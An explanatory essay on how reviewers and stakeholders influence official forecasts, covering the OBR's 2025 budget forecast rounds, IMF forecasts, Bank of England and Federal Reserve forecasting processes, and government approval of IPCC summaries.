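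The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) describes how drafts circulated between the OBR and the government before the November 2025 budget. OBR staff drafted an economic forecast and sent it to the Treasury on 17 September. Government departments used it to forecast individual taxes and spending programmes, and the OBR then challenged those forecasts. A note on the resulting fiscal forecast went to the Chancellor on 3 October. The OBR then updated the economic forecast and repeated the exercise twice. These "pre-measures" forecasts leave out the policies the Chancellor is about to announce.

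Hughes published the headroom for each round in a letter to the Treasury Committee two days after the budget. Coast FM's *Reeves fighting claims she 'lied' about deficit* (2025) reported the figures for the three rounds. The table uses the OBR's dates because the press dated the first figure to 17 September, when the OBR says it had sent out only the economic forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Headroom in 2029–30 |
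|---|---|---|
| Previous published forecast | March 2025 | £10 billion |
| First round | 3 October | −£2.5 billion |
| Second round | 20 October | £2.1 billion |
| Third and final round, before new policies | 31 October | £4.2 billion |
| Published forecast, with new policies | 26 November | £22 billion |

Most of the last increase came from policy changes rather than shading, because the Chancellor raised taxes after seeing the £4.2 billion forecast. At this stage the OBR also examined the government's estimates of what each policy would cost or raise. It could not certify three of them because ministers altered the policies after the deadline, so it used the government's figures and disclosed this. The question of whether the OBR's own judgement was influenced mainly concerns the earlier rise of £6.7 billion, from −£2.5 billion to £4.2 billion.

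### The accusation and the interest-rate window

Press reports that the forecast swung wildly are hard to reconcile with reports that the OBR gave way to pressure. The suspicion that the OBR had given the Chancellor more headroom at the last minute grew on 13 November, when government sources told Bloomberg that ministers had dropped a plan to break their manifesto because an "improved fiscal forecast" had changed headroom by about £10 billion, according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*.

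That story is inconsistent with the forecast rounds. The Chancellor had received the final pre-measures forecast on 31 October, and the OBR then adjusted it only for policies the Treasury sent. David Miles, one of the three members of the committee that runs the OBR, told the Treasury Committee that he did not know where the idea of late good news had come from.

The OBR's choice of dates for market interest rates had also aroused suspicion, because lower rates reduce the forecast cost of government debt and so increase headroom. The economic forecast used the ten working days to 10 October, but the fiscal forecast used the ten to 21 October, when rates were lower. City AM's *Did the OBR save Reeves from hiking income taxes at the Budget?* put the gain from the fall at about £1.7 billion. In July the OBR had chosen the later window because it had agreed to close its forecast early to give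 ministers more time, and it did not want the interest rates to be out of date by the budget. Tom Josephs, another member of the committee, said the choice could have helped or hurt the Treasury.

The July date comes from the OBR's own account, and the OBR (2025) did not publish the windows until 14 November. Josephs said the Treasury had known of the plan since September, so MPs asked whether the government could have moved the rates themselves through what it told the press during those days. Miles thought ministers would have had to be very clever to do so.

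### How much £6.7 billion is

The OBR puts the average absolute revision to the fourth year of its pre-measures forecast, from one published forecast to the next, at £21 billion. The £6.7 billion movement between rounds was about a third of that. But published forecasts are roughly six months apart, and only four weeks separate the first round from the third. If news arrives steadily and revisions are independent of one another, their typical size grows with the square root of the time between them. On those assumptions, £21 billion over six months corresponds to about £8 billion over four weeks, so £6.7 billion is an ordinary amount of movement.

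Josephs called the movement rather small compared with some earlier changes between rounds, and credited the OBR's efforts to settle big modelling questions during the summer. Outsiders could not check the comparison because the OBR had never before published its rounds.

The OBR expects both revenue and spending to exceed £1.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade, so a change of less than half of one per cent in either forecast would account for the whole £6.7 billion movement. A forecaster who wanted to be helpful could therefore produce it with a few slightly generous judgements that an outsider wouldn't notice. But ordinary corrections and a little news could also easily produce it.

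Each round was more favourable to the Chancellor than the last, as audience anchoring would predict. But two revisions are too few to show a pattern, since both would be favourable a quarter of the time even without anchoring. The change that helped the Chancellor most was already in the first round. Bruce, reporting for Reuters, quotes Hughes as writing that this round included higher wages and inflation, which offset the revenue lost to weaker productivity. Miles pointed to wage settlements still running at nearly 5%, a figure anybody could check.

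The productivity forecast is better evidence about influence because the Treasury, as the OBR's reader, and other forecasters favoured different estimates. The OBR cut its estimate of underlying productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points and told the Treasury on 7 August. Stewart (2025), in *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade*, reported that the expected cut would bring the OBR into line with the consensus of other experts, and that frustrated Treasury officials were pressing it to count the benefits of the government's growth plans. The OBR went ahead with the cut although the Treasury disliked it.

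Critics could answer that the OBR should have lowered its estimate sooner. The IMF and the Bank of England had already lowered theirs, and the OBR's higher estimate had suited successive governments. Miles defended the delay by saying that the pandemic and the energy shock had distorted the figures until about the middle of 2023, and that the OBR then needed two years of cleaner data. Audience anchoring would also produce a delay, and the published record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

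### What the contact log covers

The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers for each forecast. Its *Log of substantive contact* (2020) lists the date, people involved and type of each contact, with a brief summary. The entries for 16 September 2020 include an introductory meeting with the Chancellor and an emailed note on the first round. In 2025, the OBR's committee met the Chancellor to discuss the forecast on 10 October, between the first two rounds, and on 30 October, the day it finalised the third round.

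Readers can use a log of this kind to spot an unexplained meeting or challenge a denial that one took place, but not to learn how a remark affected a judgement. The log also covers only ministers, their political advisers and their private offices, while the OBR's committee held dozens of meetings with other officials. The OBR depends heavily on these officials. Robert Chote, its first chair, told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that in his time the equivalent of 125 full-time staff in government departments contributed to the forecast.

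In its 2025 outlook, the OBR stated that it had "come under no pressure" from ministers, advisers or officials to change its conclusions. This is useful testimony about how those people behaved, but it has little bearing on whether forecasters anticipated their wishes, since a forecaster can guess what a Chancellor hopes for without being pressured.

The rounds are a selected sample, because the OBR released them to clear its name and might not have done so if the forecasts had varied widely from one round to the next. The Treasury agreed to the release on the understanding that it would not set a precedent, and defended what it called a "private space" for discussing forecasts with the OBR. The Treasury, which has a stake in the forecasts, therefore has some say in whether outsiders see the drafts.

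In an earlier episode, the OBR asked the Treasury for only factual corrections to a draft of its outlook, much as an American analyst may ask of a company. The Independent's *Hands off the OBR, ministers and Treasury officials told* quotes an email in which the Treasury admitted that it was sending all its suggestions instead. In the Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016), the chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said that a Treasury minister had asked for changes that were not factual. He called this an apparent misjudgement but added that little or no damage appeared to have been done. The minister could make the request because the Chancellor's team receives the text, as well as the numbers, a few days before publication.

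### Evidence from one side only

Chote described a subtler influence. While the OBR prepared each forecast, the Treasury would bring papers arguing that policies under consideration would help the economy. He thought that in ten years it had never brought one reporting that an earlier policy was working less well than expected.

Suppose the government has ten small policies. Five will each raise output by 0.05% and five will each lower it by 0.05%, so together they have no effect. If the Treasury submits papers only on the first five, and the OBR assesses every paper correctly, the output forecast rises by 0.25%. In an economy of £3.5 trillion, that is nearly £9 billion of extra output. With taxes at 38% of output, it adds about £3 billion to forecast revenue, equal to most of the £4.2 billion of headroom. The OBR would believe its forecast, so asking its staff for their private opinion would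 not expose the bias.

In 2025 the OBR began adjusting its forecast only for policies expected to change output by at least 0.1% after five years, which happens to block this route. Hughes said that only six of the 19 policies it had previously counted would have met this threshold. None of the ten policies in the example would meet it. Large policies still qualify, and the OBR has to look for the unfavourable ones itself.

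### Before and after the OBR

Until 2010 the Treasury, the reader with the largest stake in the official forecasts, also produced them. Hughes told MPs that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's over the first three years ahead, but less accurate in years four and five. This gives some support to the idea that independence reduces shading. But the two sets of forecasts cover different periods, and the OBR's included a pandemic and an energy crisis.

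Most of the recent error in the OBR's longer-term borrowing forecasts came from a rule about spending, rather than from shading or bad luck. For much of the OBR's history, Parliament required it to use the departmental spending plans of the government, which is also one of its readers. Governments usually spend more than they plan, and Hughes attributed all of the recent borrowing error in years four and five to this. The OBR has since gained the right to substitute its own estimate of spending. This matters for headroom, which in 2025 depended on the fourth year.

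According to Chote, the Treasury's past optimism appeared more in its forecasts of corporation tax from banks and other financial firms than in its forecasts of economic growth. Many outsiders forecast growth, so an official figure that was too high would stand out, but few forecast the tax paid by one industry. An author who shades a forecast to please a reader will probably do it where there are the fewest other forecasts to compare it with.

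The process changed again in 2026. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the Treasury asked to see only one pre-measures round and received it on 18 September, nearly six weeks before the budget. The new Chancellor had already seen an initial assessment in July. Fewer rounds give the Treasury less opportunity to respond before the forecast closes, although departments still supply the tax and spending figures. The OBR again reported no pressure. Comparing 2025 with 2026 would not show whether the change reduced influence on the forecast, because energy prices and interest rates also rose sharply between the two forecasts.

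### Growth and inflation forecasts at the IMF

The IMF forecasts the economies of the governments that own it, and its staff discuss the figures with national officials. It also lends to some of those governments, so its forecasts affect whether its loans look safe. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts*, used the differences in these stakes between countries to look for political influence. They tested whether errors in growth and inflation forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005 depended on a country's politics and its debts to the IMF.

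Countries that voted with the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, in the United Nations General Assembly received lower IMF inflation forecasts as their elections approached. Low expected inflation makes a government seeking re-election look good. Countries that owed the IMF large sums also received lower inflation forecasts, which Dreher and colleagues call defensive forecasting. In that case the IMF itself has a stake, because a gloomy forecast would reflect badly on its lending.

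The timing of elections strengthens the argument. A country's friendship with the United States may be correlated with many other things that affect inflation, but few of them change as a vote approaches. However, governments often spend more before elections, and forecasters who underestimate this will predict too little inflation even if they are not trying to please anyone. That would explain the difference only if governments friendly to the United States raise spending before elections more than others do.

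IMF staff normally assume that a borrower will carry out the policies it has promised, as the OBR assumed that ministers would keep to their spending plans. If borrowers often fall short, the forecasts will be too optimistic even when the staff are candid. In *IMF Forecasts* (2014), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that growth forecasts for lending programmes were mostly unbiased, but tended to be too optimistic for exceptionally large loans. Staff usually corrected the optimism at the programme's first review. This could be because the IMF's board had already approved the loan, so nobody needed a favourable forecast to secure it, or because staff had seen which promises the borrower was keeping.

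## From staff draft to committee forecast at central banks

At a central bank, staff economists draft forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. A committee of policymakers questions the draft before setting interest rates, which themselves affect the forecast. At some central banks, including the Bank of England, the committee then publishes the forecast as its own. Unlike the Chancellor, who can only comment on the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast, a central bank's policymakers can rewrite the draft and then use interest rates to change the outcome.

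The effect of review is unusually hard to score because the committee can act on the draft and change the outcome. Suppose staff project inflation of 3% in two years if interest rates follow the path that financial markets expect. In response, the committee raises rates by more than markets expected, and inflation turns out to be 2%. The draft was off by one percentage point, but it may have been exactly right about what would have happened had rates followed the expected path. The committee also knows better than its staff what it intends to do, so it should be able to improve on their forecast even if it understands the economy no better than they do.

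### One forecasting round

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, four of whom the Chancellor appoints from outside the Bank. It aims to keep inflation close to 2% and publishes a three-year forecast four times a year. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how staff and the committee produce the forecast. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the process at the Bank's invitation and sat in on meetings in the forecast round that ended in November 2023.

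A round begins about six weeks before the interest-rate decision, when the statistics office releases new national accounts. Staff update the last published forecast with new data. About five weeks before publication, they hold a "constraints meeting" to settle the figures for the current quarter and the next, mostly from recent data and short-term forecasts. For example, they forecast near-term inflation by adding up separate forecasts for the prices of many goods and services. Then they extend the forecast over the remaining quarters.

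The committee sees this draft three or four weeks before the decision. Staff present the provisional forecast, explain its main assumptions and suggest questions that need more work, and members respond. Staff and members then meet repeatedly to discuss particular issues, and staff revise the numbers. About a week before the decision, the committee discusses a nearly final version. It approves the forecast and accompanying text in the last few days, votes on interest rates on a Wednesday and publishes everything on the Thursday.

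Members can change the numbers by adding judgements, the Bank's term for adjustments to its models' output. Before Bernanke's review, for example, members came to think high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the inflation and wage forecasts. Judgements normally carry over from one round to the next. If the committee adds 0.2 points to the inflation forecast in February and another 0.2 in May, the staff's August draft already includes 0.4 points of the committee's judgement. If the committee then approves that draft unchanged, comparing it with the published forecast would show no effect of review.

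Until 2025 the Bank described the published forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase that nobody had defined. Bailey (2025), the Bank's governor, said in *Monetary policy in uncertain times* that its meaning was open to negotiation, and that this ambiguity had let nine individually accountable people share one forecast. Members who disagreed could say so in speeches, but they could not formally dissent from the forecast as they could from an interest-rate decision. In 2012 a reviewer, Stockton, had proposed that members vote on the forecast, but the Bank did not take up the idea.

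The committee's published forecast sometimes differed from what its members expected, because it takes future interest rates from market prices, and taxes and spending from the government's latest announcement. In November 2022 market prices implied such high interest rates that the forecast showed a long recession. The governor told reporters that the committee's own view of the right rate was closer to leaving it unchanged, and under that assumption the recession was much shallower. A researcher would have been wrong to treat the published number as a record of the reviewers' opinion, although the difference did not come from herding or shading, since the Bank states its assumptions openly.

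### Small changes and old judgements

Bernanke thought the process suffered at times from "excessive incrementalism", a bias toward small changes. He wrote that starting from the last forecast is usually sensible but can delay recognition that the economy has changed. Judgements that nobody re-examines can also hide faults in the models they correct. He recommended that staff trace the sources of large errors and meet committee members regularly to consider whether to change a key assumption outright. These meetings would be similar to the "forecast challenge" meetings some interviewees remembered, at which staff aired alternative views.

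The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers forecasts published from February 2015 to August 2025 and includes a version of Nordhaus's test of whether past revisions predict later ones. Inflation forecasts passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.07, and wage forecasts passed with 0.21. Growth and unemployment forecasts failed clearly. These failures would point to incremental revision, and so support Bernanke, only if the correlation were positive, and a p-value does not show its sign. The unemployment result also has an explanation unrelated to the committee's caution. During the pandemic the Bank had to assume that the government's job-support scheme would end on the date ministers had announced, but they kept extending it.

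Errors that persist for years are better evidence of stale assumptions. From 2015 to 2019, unemployment averaged 0.8 points below the Bank's two-year forecasts and one point below its three-year forecasts. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office had already found the same bias in 2015. Wage growth fell short of the two-year forecasts by 0.8 points in those years, then exceeded them by 3.1 points from 2022. Outside forecasters' unemployment errors were 10% to 20% larger than the Bank's at horizons of one to three years, so whatever made the Bank slow to adjust probably affected them too.

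Bank staff also compared the published forecasts with those of COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run on comparable market assumptions and without judgement. The table gives the typical size of the model's errors as a multiple of the published forecast's errors, so a figure above 1 means the published forecast was more accurate.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
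|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The largest gains are in the current quarter, for which staff had timely data that the model did not use. For inflation two and three years ahead, which matters most for interest rates, the published forecast was no better than the model. The comparison favours COMPASS, because staff used the 2025 version, whose treatment of energy prices they had improved after the 2022 energy shock. It also does not separate the committee's judgements from other influences on the published forecast, such as other models and staff adjustments. Binder and Sekkel (2023) note in their survey, *Central Bank Forecasting*, that any independent staff forecast at the Bank of England stays private. Outsiders therefore have only indirect evidence about what its committee adds.

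### A lower bar for approval

In May 2025 Bailey announced that staff would propose a baseline projection and that a majority of the MPC would need to agree only that it was reasonable. The MNI article *Perceptions Gap Between BOE Projections And MPC* called this "seemingly a lower bar". The change should bring the published number closer to the staff's draft. A member who would once have argued for 2.4% may now accept 2.1% because she finds it reasonable. Members bargain less, but they also put up less resistance to any anchoring the staff's draft causes.

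Members have other ways to disagree. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explain that from November 2025 the minutes would include each member's account of their policy views. The committee also stopped using judgement to tilt the fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes around the forecast, and now describes the balance of risks in words. In April 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast.

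Taylor (2026), an MPC member, later argued in *Central reservations* that staff cannot build a scenario without a central case to depart from, so a central forecast exists even when the Bank of England doesn't publish it. On the usual assumptions, the unpublished forecast lay between two of the published scenarios. Taylor welcomed the greater role of staff but thought a clean separation between their forecast and the committee's was still some way off. By November 2026, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again contained a central projection, along with two scenarios.

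### Whether policymakers improve on staff

Other central banks divide the work differently, and some eventually release both sets of numbers.

| Central bank | Policymakers' part in the forecast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Revise the staff's draft with them and approve the result | The approved forecast at once, but no staff draft |
| Bank of Canada | Receive a complete staff forecast and agree their own | The policymakers' forecast at once, the staff's after five years |
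| Federal Reserve | Receive the staff's forecast and each write their own | Anonymous individual projections at once, the staff's forecast after five years |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Use the staff's forecast without approving it | The staff's forecast at once |

Bernanke suggests that the Federal Reserve and the ECB keep policymakers out of the staff's work because their committees are large and scattered, which makes joint drafting impractical. The separation is incomplete at the ECB, whose staff prepare the June and December forecasts with staff from the national central banks, whose governors sit on the ECB's Governing Council. At the Federal Reserve, influence runs mostly from staff to policymakers, because policymakers receive the staff's forecast before their meeting and it strongly influences their own.

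The American and Canadian records are direct evidence. A natural test regresses the outcome on both forecasts:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × policymakers' forecast + error

If policymakers know something useful that the staff do not, c will be above zero. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3% and policymakers forecast 2.6%. If b is 1 and a and c are zero, the best prediction is still 3%, and moving toward 2.6% would add noise.

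In a 2008 paper, Christina and David Romer compared staff forecasts with those of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, from 1979 to 2001. According to Binder and Sekkel, they found that the policymakers added no useful information and suggested that the committee might do better to take the staff's forecast as given. The result is striking because FOMC members had read the staff's forecast before making their own and knew more than the staff about their own intentions. But the comparison covers fewer than fifty rounds, because the committee forecast only twice a year in that period.

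Later researchers have offered reasons why the FOMC's forecasts might look worse than its members' judgement. Ellison and Sargent note that the gaps between the staff's and the committee's forecasts are small, and argue that the committee's numbers may describe a worst case. A policymaker who doubts the staff's model might want to know how badly things could go if it is wrong, so that she can choose an interest rate that would still work tolerably. Her forecast would then be inaccurate on average because she never meant it as her best guess. The forecasts also depend on assumptions about policy. Since 2007 each FOMC participant has projected the economy under the policy she thinks appropriate, so if her colleagues outvote her, her projection will miss even if she was right about everything else.

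Individual members may also know things that the committee's combined forecast loses. Binder and Sekkel cite work by Ellis and Liu in which the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks improved on the staff's forecasts of the real economy, while the governors in Washington improved on the staff's inflation forecasts. The regional presidents hear from local businesses, which may explain part of this difference. Champagne and colleagues found that the Bank of Canada's policymakers forecast inflation more accurately than their staff but did no better on growth. Some of the policymakers' advantage on inflation may come from timing, because they publish some weeks after the staff present and receive new business and consumer surveys and an update on current conditions in between.

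### Forecasts as arguments

The Romers also found that the gap between the FOMC's forecasts and the staff's helped to predict monetary policy shocks, which are interest-rate changes not explained by the central bank's usual response to the economy. They suggested that policymakers were acting on information they did not actually have. But the causation could run the other way, since a member who already wants higher interest rates has a reason to forecast higher inflation. Bernanke heard a similar worry several times at the Bank of England, where people asked whether the committee used the forecast as much to rationalise its decision as to inform it.

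Forecasts by FOMC members without a vote offer some evidence on motives. Most regional presidents vote only in some years, but all of them submit forecasts. Tillmann found that non-voting members who preferred tighter policy systematically forecast more inflation than the consensus. This link proves little by itself, because anyone who honestly expects high inflation will also want tighter policy. It is more suggestive among non-voters because a forecast is one of the few ways they can influence the decision. Rülke and Tillmann found that non-voters' inflation forecasts anti-herd, meaning they move away from the consensus. Clements's objection that noisy forecasts also look like anti-herding applies to that result. Noise alone would not explain Tillmann's earlier finding, because it would not make members' forecasts line up with their policy preferences.

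There is also evidence of herding. Nunes found that FOMC members gave public forecasts more weight than was best for the accuracy of their own, and suggested that policymakers may want to represent a range of public views. Eichler and Lahner found signs of audience anchoring at the regional banks, whose presidents' forecasts showed a stronger regional bias shortly before their elections to office. All of these studies compare policymakers' forecasts with other people's forecasts or with outcomes, and none has a record of what members would have forecast in private.

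### Forecasts that return to the target

In November 2026, with inflation at 3.5%, the Bank of England projected that it would rise to about 5% by the middle of 2027 and then start falling back toward the 2% target. Central bank forecasts often show inflation returning to target, whether it starts above or below. A committee has an obvious interest in such a forecast, because predicting that inflation will still be far from target in three years is close to predicting that the committee will fail.

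The Bank of England has a further reason to publish inflation forecasts near its 2% target. Its forecast assumes the interest rates that markets expect, so if it shows inflation above 2% in the second or third year, traders conclude that the committee thinks rates need to be higher than they expected. Suppose the staff's draft shows 1.7% in the third year and the committee is content with the market path. Publishing 1.7% would suggest that the committee wants lower rates, so members have a reason to find arguments for 2%. Taylor says the committee did at times make a substantial judgemental adjustment when projected inflation strayed too far from the target.

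Taylor also has some evidence that this distorted recent forecasts. When the Bank used its COMPASS model to explain its published forecasts, the model needed a run of unexplained boosts to demand. These held inflation near 2% in the later years of the forecast, when high interest rates would otherwise have pushed it lower. The boosts did not occur, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank kept revising its inflation forecasts down and its estimates of spare capacity up. Taylor thought the forecasts implied excessively tight policy, so this account suits his side of the committee's argument. Members may instead have honestly expected consumers to spend more. Taylor mentions that the Bank had expected saving to fall as the economy recovered, but it stayed high.

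Forecasts can be biased toward the inflation target and still have an average error of zero. If inflation comes out 0.4 points below forecast when it starts below target, and 0.4 points above forecast when it starts above, the errors cancel over equal numbers of each. Researchers therefore have to split the forecasts by where inflation stood when forecasters made them. Granziera and colleagues did this for the ECB in a 2024 study and found that it was more likely to forecast too much inflation when inflation was below target and too little when it was above.

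Forecasters have good reason to expect inflation to return to target, because a competent central bank will change interest rates until it does. This explains why the forecasts converge on 2%, but not why their errors depend on where inflation started. If policy had worked as the forecasters assumed, inflation should have come in above and below their forecasts about equally often, whatever its starting level. The ECB's pattern of errors implies that its forecasters expected inflation to return to target faster than it did.

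Staff could have made that mistake without any pressure from policymakers. The ECB's Governing Council does not approve the staff's forecast, so committee sign-off cannot be the cause there, although staff may still anticipate what the Council wants. A model can produce the same bias. In COMPASS, the Bank of England's model, people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%, and Bernanke reports that its forecasts tend to return the economy to normal too quickly. There are also few independent episodes to learn from, since euro area inflation was below target for most of 2013 to 2020 and well above it in 2022.

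The Bank of England's record has the same weakness. Its two-year inflation forecasts were nearly unbiased from 2015 to 2019, but from 2022 inflation exceeded them by 3.9 percentage points on average. A lean toward the target would produce errors in that direction, but the Bank's alternative models showed a similar bias after 2020, and the Bank estimates that unforeseen energy prices account for about half of the largest error, 8.2 points in late 2022. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the persistence of inflation after that peak. Bank researchers suspect that the forecasts underestimated how strongly wages feed into prices. The committee's judgements about wages were meant to correct that kind of mistake, so its members were probably pushing the forecast away from the target in this episode.

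Researchers could use the archives of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada to test more precisely where the bias toward 2% comes from. They could separate the staff inflation forecasts above target from those below it and check whether policymakers moved both groups toward 2%. If they did, and the changes made the forecasts less accurate, the bias would come from the policymakers. If the staff forecasts were already biased, the cause would be the models or what staff expected their superiors to want.

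### What private forecasters do with the published number

Central banks also publish forecasts to influence what other people expect. Binder and Sekkel quote Axel Weber, a former president of Germany's central bank, who said publication helps anchor the expectations of firms and households. The private forecasters whom researchers use as a benchmark are part of that audience.

Private forecasters have had good reasons to pay attention to central banks. In a 2000 paper, the Romers found that the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were more accurate than private ones. The staff's forecasts were secret at the time, but private forecasters could infer part of what the Federal Reserve knew from its changes in interest rates. Later work generally confirmed that central banks had an advantage, though Binder and Sekkel conclude that it has weakened over time. Even when a central bank has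 no better information about the economy, private forecasters may move toward its published forecast because it reveals something about how the bank intends to act.

Private forecasts are a weaker check on a central bank when they move toward its published numbers. Suppose outside forecasters expect 2.6% inflation in two years, the central bank publishes 2.0%, and they move a third of the way, to 2.4%. A committee that sees the gap shrink may take this as support for its own number, although no outsider has found new evidence for it. In the Bank of England's evaluation, outside forecasters' errors for inflation and growth were about the same size as the Bank's. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.90 between the Bank's errors and outsiders' errors in forecasting unemployment a year ahead. Much of that similarity would have arisen even if no outsider had read the Bank's reports, because the pandemic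 surprised everyone at once.

Financial markets also feed the published forecast back into the next one. Taylor says that when the forecast shows inflation on target in the second or third year, traders tend to take it as an endorsement of the interest rates they expect, and the Bank then uses those expected rates in its next forecast. Firms may react as well. If they believe a forecast of 2% and set prices and wages accordingly, they help make it come true, and the committee's forecast will look more accurate partly because the Bank published it.

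## How review and approval change IPCC likelihood statements

Governments have a more formal role in the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than in most forecasts. Scientists draft its reports, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most readers see, line by line and by consensus. The IPCC expresses many of its forecasts in words with fixed meanings, so changing one adverb in the summary can change the published probability. Drafts, comments and notes from the approval meetings survive for several reports. They show directly how the wording changed, but provide much less evidence of what probabilities the scientists had in mind.

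### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's likelihood scale links phrases to ranges of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

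Fixed ranges prevent the confusion Kent found among colleagues who had all agreed to "serious possibility", but the ranges overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so replacing "very likely" with "likely" never makes a true statement false. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore ask for a weaker term without asking the authors to print an error, while one that wants a stronger term needs evidence for it. The scale also hides some changes in the authors' estimates. If an estimate falls from 97% to 91% during review, they can keep "very likely", but if it falls from 91% to 89%, they have to choose a weaker term.

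Confidence is separate from likelihood. It is a judgement about the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree on it. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to authors, which *ClimateX* (2023) used to test language models on climate statements, has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with very high confidence that the next toss is about as likely as not to come up heads. A forecaster with a single doubtful model might think a drought very likely but have low confidence in that estimate.

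The likelihood and confidence scales were harder to tell apart in the 2007 reports because the IPCC defined both by odds. "Very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten of being right, and "high confidence" meant about eight in ten.

### From outline to approval

Governments influence a report before it is written. They approve an outline of chapter titles and topics, and De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how this gives them a chance to propose questions and object to terminology. They also nominate authors, although the IPCC's elected bureau chooses among the nominees.

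The authors write a first draft of the full report. Any interested expert may comment on it, according to the IPCC's factsheet on its review process. The authors revise the report and write a first draft of the summary, and experts and governments review the two together. After another revision, only governments send written comments on the summary, and the authors revise it again. Delegates and authors then meet for several days to go through the summary sentence by sentence.

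The three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and mitigation, received the following numbers of comments on the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

| | First draft (experts) | Second draft (experts and governments) | Final draft of the summary (governments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 |
| Impacts | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 |
| Mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 |

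The last round draws fewer comments, but on a much shorter text. The draft mitigation summary had about 40 pages, and governments sent more than 120 comments per page. Authors reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes those drafts, the comments and the replies with the final report. The IPCC does not promise written replies in the last round. For the 2007 physical science report, it restricted access to the draft summary that governments considered.

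In the approval session, delegates can change a sentence only if they all agree and the new version is consistent with the underlying chapters, whose authors are in the room. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing each line. The IPCC then lets authors change the chapters to match the approved summary and list the changes. When a chapter and the summary agree, readers therefore cannot be sure that the chapter's wording came first.

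### Counting the changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts governments received with the approved text for all eight summaries in the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest, as authors and delegates added explanations and qualifications. When delegates could not agree, the text shrank. In the 2014 mitigation summary, a section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries by region or income were removed.

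Mach and colleagues classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary by purpose. Of these, 598 were made before the approval session and 288 during it. The earlier revisions focused on clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while those made in the session more often concerned policy relevance, additional examples and emphasis.

Changes in the degree of qualification, the category that would best fit a new likelihood term, made up 5% of the purposes Mach and colleagues assigned to revisions. Most revisions had two purposes, so the category, which appears 89 times, applied to about one revision in ten. The share of revisions was 9% before the session and 12% during it, a difference that chance could easily produce. These counts do not show how many revisions changed a likelihood term, or whether the summary became more or less certain.

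Three of the four researchers, Mach, Mastrandrea and Field, had edited the summary they were classifying, and Field had co-chaired the working group that wrote it. They knew why each change had been made, while an outsider would have had to guess. But people who have defended a text through a week of negotiation may see their own revisions as improvements in clarity and rigour. Mach did the coding, and Freeman, who had not edited the summary, checked it.

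Governments may have influenced even the two thirds of revisions that came before the session. The authors made those revisions after reading the governments' written comments, and they could also have been anticipating objections.

### Whose comments authors accept

In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) matched governments' 4,954 comments on the draft 2022 mitigation summary to the changes IPCC authors made. The IPCC authors incorporated about 31% of the comments and deleted something in response to about 8%. The researchers counted any change that addressed a comment, in letter or spirit, as incorporation, so these figures include minor changes.

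They also found that IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments from the governments of the countries where they worked. If academics working in Britain made up 12% of the authors responsible for a passage, a British government comment on it was about nine percentage points more likely to be accepted. The estimate accounts for some countries sending better comments in general and some passages attracting more changes, but not for a country's expertise in a particular topic. A country with many solar researchers may supply authors for the energy chapter and also send unusually good comments on solar power, and the authors would then be right to accept more of them.

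Crippa and Bayer favor a career-based explanation. Governments influence appointments and research funding, so academics have reasons to please their own government. The effect was strongest for academics and weak for authors employed outside research. But in an experiment where they showed 167 IPCC authors invented draft statements with invented government comments, the authors were no more likely to accept a comment attributed to their own government. The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect, and Crippa and Bayer note that authors in the real process, unlike the participants, can defend a decision by referring to the full report.

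Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments comment most on passages that affect their national interests, such as those on oil production, beef consumption and vulnerability to climate change. Some governments may be obstructing the global assessment, and others may be correcting it where it overlooks local conditions.

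### Human causation in the 2007 report

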